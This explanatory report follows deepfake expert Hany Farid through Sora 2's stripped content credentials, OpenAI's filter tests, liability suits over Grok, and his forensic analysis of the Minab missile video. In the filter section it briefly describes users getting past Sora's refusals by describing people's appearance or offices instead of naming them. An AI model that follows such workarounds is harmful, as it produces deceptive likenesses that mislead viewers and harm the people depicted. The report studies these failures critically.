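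Content credentials helped ordinary viewers even less. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained the credentials and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Farid had stressed that a forger can easily remove the credentials, but in this test all eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube gave users any notice, in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft each own at least one of the platforms and sit on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

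Some Sora videos may never have had credentials. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user's report on files checked with the official tools, found credentials only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark. This conflicts with OpenAI's promise. It may also conflict with the Post's check, unless the Post's clip was also downloaded without the visible watermark.

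OpenAI's internal detection system might have filled the gap, but outsiders couldn't use it. The company had closed the Sora app by May 2026, when, according to AI Productivity, it announced a public checking tool and said it would expand its use of SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

In OpenAI's own tests with thousands of hostile prompts, its filters stopped between 95.1% (for violence and gore) and 99.7% of forbidden videos, depending on the category. The categories cover sex, self-harm, violence, extremism and forbidden political persuasion, but not deception. OpenAI concedes in the system card that some deceptive content depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect. This largely explains how NewsGuard could still make 16 false news videos despite the filters' high scores.

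Farid gave an example of a weak filter: Sora refused prompts that named Hitler, so users described his appearance instead. OpenAI closed some similar gaps. On 10 October NewsGuard got a lookalike of Ukraine's president by describing his office, but the same prompt failed five days later. Farid complained that the company was adding safeguards only after it had seen the damage, as social media companies had done for 20 years.

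### Altman's case for early release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that it was better to release Sora with safeguards while OpenAI was still ahead, so that society could get used to fake video before unrestricted models arrived. He expected that within months or years anybody would be able to make a video of anyone, with no watermark, using models that OpenAI didn't control, and he thought that people ignore warnings about such technology until they can try it. He called this approach "co-evolution" and told reporters, "I actually don't know anything else that works," as Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*. In another interview, he spoke of getting society "inoculated".

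Farid accepts Altman's forecast. He told 404 Media in October that it was "just a matter of time" before somebody released a model without safeguards. But he rejects Altman's conclusion. On WBUR he summarized the argument as "if we don't do it, somebody else will" and asked whether the maker of a deadly biological weapon could use the same excuse. He said the harms were not unintended consequences, because everybody knew what people would do with the app. He also said Altman never named a benefit other than profit.

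Farid is right that the harms were foreseeable. OpenAI's system card, published on launch day, lists "nonconsensual use of likeness or misleading generations" as risks. His comparison with a biological weapon is much weaker, because a weapon has no harmless use and Farid himself thinks it "really cool" that a talented young person can now make short films. Altman told reporters that profit was not among his top ten concerns with Sora. In NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025), three former OpenAI employees described investor pressure to dazzle the world again. One of them defended the release in nearly the same words that Farid had mocked.

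Altman's argument depends on a period in which the best videos come with safeguards, an objection Farid didn't raise in the interview. That period ended after six days, when OpenAI opened Sora 2 to developers without the watermark on 6 October. When reporters asked how the company would protect the developer version, Altman gave no specific answer.

Society has shown little sign of adapting so far. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, AI-generated videos and satellite images of the fighting collected hundreds of millions of views, according to Copeland's BBC Verify report, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*. Views don't measure belief, though, and people may have watched with more suspicion than a year earlier. By then, Sora was no longer doing much to help people adapt. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would drop the product, a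 decision that Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed to a shortage of computing power and a narrower business focus. The app closed on 26 April and the API on 24 September.

### Product liability

Farid wants software companies to be financially liable for harm their products cause. Victims can sue a manufacturer that sells a physical product it knew or should have known would cause harm. He told WBUR that software companies have largely escaped this liability, so they have no financial reason to test a product properly before releasing it. He expected nothing from the federal government for three years and put his hopes in the courts.

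The usual obstacle is Section 230, a US law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Farid told Scientific American that it most likely doesn't cover generative AI, because the company's own system creates the content. He is also scathing about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images that he helped draft early on. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image, but he says it doesn't hold the maker of a "nudify" app responsible.

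As of December 2026, no US court appears to have issued a final judgment holding the maker of a video generator liable for its users' videos. The closest cases concern sexualised pictures of real people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Six months later the parties were still disputing whether a court in New York or Texas should hear the case, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). KQED reported that a similar suit in California was held up by a dispute over which terms of service bound the plaintiffs.

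Minnesota has gone further with a law that, since 1 August 2026, has banned AI products that generate nudified images of people. The law names no company but plainly covers xAI's image and video tool, Grok Imagine. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), but he has not yet decided whether it is constitutional. xAI turned to the federal appeals court, whose review may settle what a company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable, as Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*.

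Farid hopes liability will make companies cautious, and the case already offers some support for his theory. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines. However, a company that wants a law struck down also has reason to stress what the law would cost it.

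It would be much harder to hold anyone liable for the food-stamp videos. St. Clair can point to pictures of herself and to the company whose system made them. The woman in the TikTok interview doesn't exist, and the video harmed millions of benefit recipients, none of whom appears in it.

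## Farid's doubts about his own eyes in 2026

In December 2025 Farid told WBUR that people could no longer reliably tell fake still images or fake voices from real ones. He expected the same to be true of video within a year. In September 2024 he had prematurely described videos of people talking and moving as passing through the uncanny valley.

Experiments support what he said about images and voices. In 2022 he and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University published a test that mixed 400 computer-generated faces with 400 photographs of real people. The 315 volunteers each judged 128 faces and were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people first learned what to look for and got feedback after every answer, but they were right only 59% of the time.

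Farid followed with the voice study in 2024, working with his doctoral student Sarah Barrington and the vision scientist Emily Cooper, who is also his wife. Listeners who compared a cloned voice with the real speaker thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a clone as AI-generated about 60% of the time, better than chance. Farid considers both media to be through the uncanny valley, so his forecast for video could come true even if people still do noticeably better than guessing at spotting fakes.

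By June 2026 he seemed to think that it had. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reported that, according to his research, most people could no longer tell real photos, videos or voice recordings from AI-generated ones. The article gave no figures for video, so the public evidence is thinner for video than for faces.

The forecast was plausible on technical grounds. Fortune (2025) attributed the jump in realism to models that separate a person's identity from their movements, so the face stays stable while the person talks and turns. OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora, but the forecast did not depend on that product. Farid told WBUR that even if OpenAI had done enough to prevent harm, there would be another company.

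### The New York Times profile

On 14 June 2026, The New York Times published Saslow's *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*. Farid had begun to fail his own tests, and he said, "I feel like I'm going blind." In an excerpt on the news site theOrcasonian, he says he now draws shadow lines in his head for every image he sees. He predicts that "within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless."

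Taken literally, Farid's statement is too strong. Reviewers for Du and colleagues' benchmark could still confirm visible errors in clips from recent generators. But they were looking for errors, and people scrolling through a feed usually aren't. Farid was also weary when he spoke. He said of Silicon Valley, "I can't stand this place anymore," and he and Cooper were about to leave California for the country.

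According to PYMNTS, Farid told a class at Berkeley that he still trusted his abilities but that each investigation takes time. His analysis can measure things that the eye misses. Huxiu's *全球顶尖深伪专家法里德不再相信自己的眼睛* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the profile, gives the example of a pulse. Blood pumping through a real face slightly changes the colour of the skin, and Farid can sometimes recover the heartbeat from a video, while a generated face shows no pulse.

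His confidence is harder to reconcile with Iowa Public Radio's report in July that fakes were evading tools he had created. Perhaps he trusts an investigation that combines many checks more than he trusts any single program. The poor results of older detectors on Sora 2 would justify that.

### The missile video

The profile opens with a seven-second video of a missile coming down near a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A strike on the school on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, had killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The video began to circulate on 8 March, after Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, first published it.

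Someone emailed Farid to ask, "Is this an internet hoax or an international war crime?" He had reviewed dozens of convincing fakes of bombings, plane crashes and executions in the previous few days. Saslow writes that Farid was nearly certain this was another fake.

Farid examined the clip frame by frame. Respekt's *Přední světový odborník na deepfake už nevěří vlastním očím* (2026), a Czech translation of the profile, describes his first checks. The camera shook like a phone held by an amateur, and the shadows were geometrically consistent. The sound of the explosion followed the impact by a short delay that matched the speed of sound. Sound takes a little over a second to travel a quarter of a mile, so a forger would have to choose a plausible distance and delay the sound accordingly.

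He also measured the missile's length from the pixels and got about 18 feet, which Huxiu says was exactly right. The Washington Post's *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026) describes another check, on the missile's path. A shaky camera makes a missile jump around the frame, so an analyst has to correct for the camera's movement before plotting the flight. Farid found that the missile had flown in a straight line, which would be tricky to fake in moving footage.

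According to Huxiu, Farid watched the clip at least a hundred times and consulted other experts, and everything suggested that it was real. After a full day he still could not bring himself to write that, and instead wrote that there was no convincing evidence that anyone had faked it.

Huxiu treats this wording as a sign of Farid's doubt, but he had used similar wording before. When the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked him about security camera footage from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, he said he found "no evidence of AI generation" in one clip that he thought was probably real. Such wording is sound practice because a clean result rules out only the errors the analyst looked for.

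Others reached the same conclusion by other methods. Siwei Lyu found no signs of AI in the missile video. Reporters at The Washington Post matched a small tower and a clinic's sign and gate to maps and satellite images, and eight munitions experts said the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk. Matching landmarks alone could not rule out an animated photograph, which Farid had suspected in the Evin Prison case, but his measurements made that less likely here.

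The email's description of the clip was still wrong. Smoke is already rising from the area of the school when the missile appears, and the Post concluded that the missile probably hit the naval base next door. The video mattered because the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, which made it more likely that US forces had also hit the school.

### Speed and volume

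Farid thinks careful work of this kind usually comes too late. He told his class that an average social media post gets half of all its attention in under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said.

But the average post is a poor guide to the fakes that worry Farid, because most posts reach few people and soon stop spreading, while these fakes spread for hours or days. The missile video had 1.1 million views by the time he was examining it, and CBS News was still discussing it seven months later. A correction that takes a day comes too late for the first million viewers but can still reach many others.

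In this case, the public didn't have to wait for Farid either. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) reported that the clip seemed authentic on 8 March, the day it began to circulate. The online research group Bellingcat had already worked out where it was filmed, and NPR confirmed the location.

The number of fakes is the bigger problem. Several organisations will check a video that may show a war crime, but nobody can do that for thousands of lesser clips. Huxiu estimates that one forger can make several hundred fakes in an afternoon, while Farid can properly examine only a dozen or so a day. According to Kupferschmidt, Farid acknowledges that the scale of AI-generated misinformation is overwhelming. In Sokhal's *Missiles That Never Flew*, Farid recalls that ten years ago a deepfake was obvious and people could debunk it quickly.

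### Is half of it fake?

In October 2026, CBS News summarized Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, but did not define "fake" or give a source for the number.

"Fake" might mean anything that AI generated, including cartoons that deceive nobody, or only material that people mistake for real, which would be a much smaller share. It might also cover genuine footage with a false caption, which needs no AI. The share also depends on whether one counts videos or views. If one fake gets ten million views and nine real videos get a million each, a tenth of the videos are fake, but the fake gets more than half of the views.

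Farid's own work is no basis for an estimate either. People send him material they already doubt, so fakes are probably far more common in his inbox than online in general. Until someone publishes a count from a random sample of widely viewed posts, the figure is best read as an expert's impression.

An exaggerated figure could also add to the liar's dividend. After days of looking at fakes, Farid first guessed wrong about the missile video. He then spent a day testing that guess, which most viewers will not do.

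### Real footage that people call fake

On WBUR, Farid said people in Australia had spent the previous weekend dismissing real images and videos as fake, evidently referring to the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. He thought they did this because the story didn't fit their narrative. He said people now call things real or fake depending on whether they like them.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". Huxiu cites two attempts to exploit it in court. Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the safety of self-driving might be deepfakes, and lawyers for people accused over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol suggested that AI might have generated the evidence. Lawyers who argue this way only have to raise a doubt, and the other side then has to pay for an investigation.

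The Minab strike shows the tactic and its limits. President Trump suggested that images of the destruction were AI-generated, according to Democracy Now! But he also gave explanations that didn't depend on the images being fake. The day before the missile video appeared, he said Iran had carried out the strike. Later, CBS News reported, he called the Tomahawk "very generic" and said the US sold it to other countries. Forensic analysis can test whether a video is fake but cannot establish who fired the missile.

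### Live calls

Farid is more hopeful about live calls than about files, but real-time fakes are already good enough to startle people. During a Zoom call before the WBUR programme, he switched his face to Sam Altman's in front of the producer, Claire Donnelly. The swap covered only his eyebrows to his chin.

Someone used a clone of Farid's voice to call a lawyer who was working with him on a sensitive case, and the call seemed to come from Farid's number. The lawyer eventually grew suspicious and called back. Farid told Scientific American that the two then agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. He and his wife also have one for emergencies, such as a supposed accident or kidnapping.

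A code word works however good the fake becomes, because it tests what the caller knows. Calling back on a known number also works in most cases. These checks are a better reason for optimism about calls than the detection software from Farid's company, whose accuracy is unproven. Viewers of a recorded video, such as one of an air strike, have no equally simple defence because they can't question it.

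### What Farid tells the public to do

Because visual clues go out of date quickly, Farid told ABC17 News in March 2026 that people should choose credible news outlets over "random accounts", especially during a war.

On WBUR he went further and told listeners to delete social media apps from their phones. One of his students had done so and found he still used the services when he needed them, but no longer mindlessly. Farid also supports Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, though he joked that the age limit should be 30.

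Barrington, the student who worked on the voice study, is less gloomy. She calls the contest with forgers an arms race and "part of the job". In an interview with Bensen (2026), she advises people to step back from the content and ask who posted it, why and how. She says this takes five seconds and can protect people from most disinformation and fraud.

Her questions would have helped with the food-stamp videos, which came from accounts with no reporting behind them. They would have been less useful for the missile video on the morning of 8 March. That video was real, but it came from a semi-official news agency of a country at war, and The Tehran Times had posted an obvious Veo fake the year before, so a sensible viewer who asked only about the source would have distrusted it.

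Farid's advice would have worked better that day, because NPR and the Post both got the story right. It is not foolproof, since Fox News reported a fake food-stamp video as genuine. But reputable outlets have time to check, and people who wait for them don't have to spot fakes themselves.
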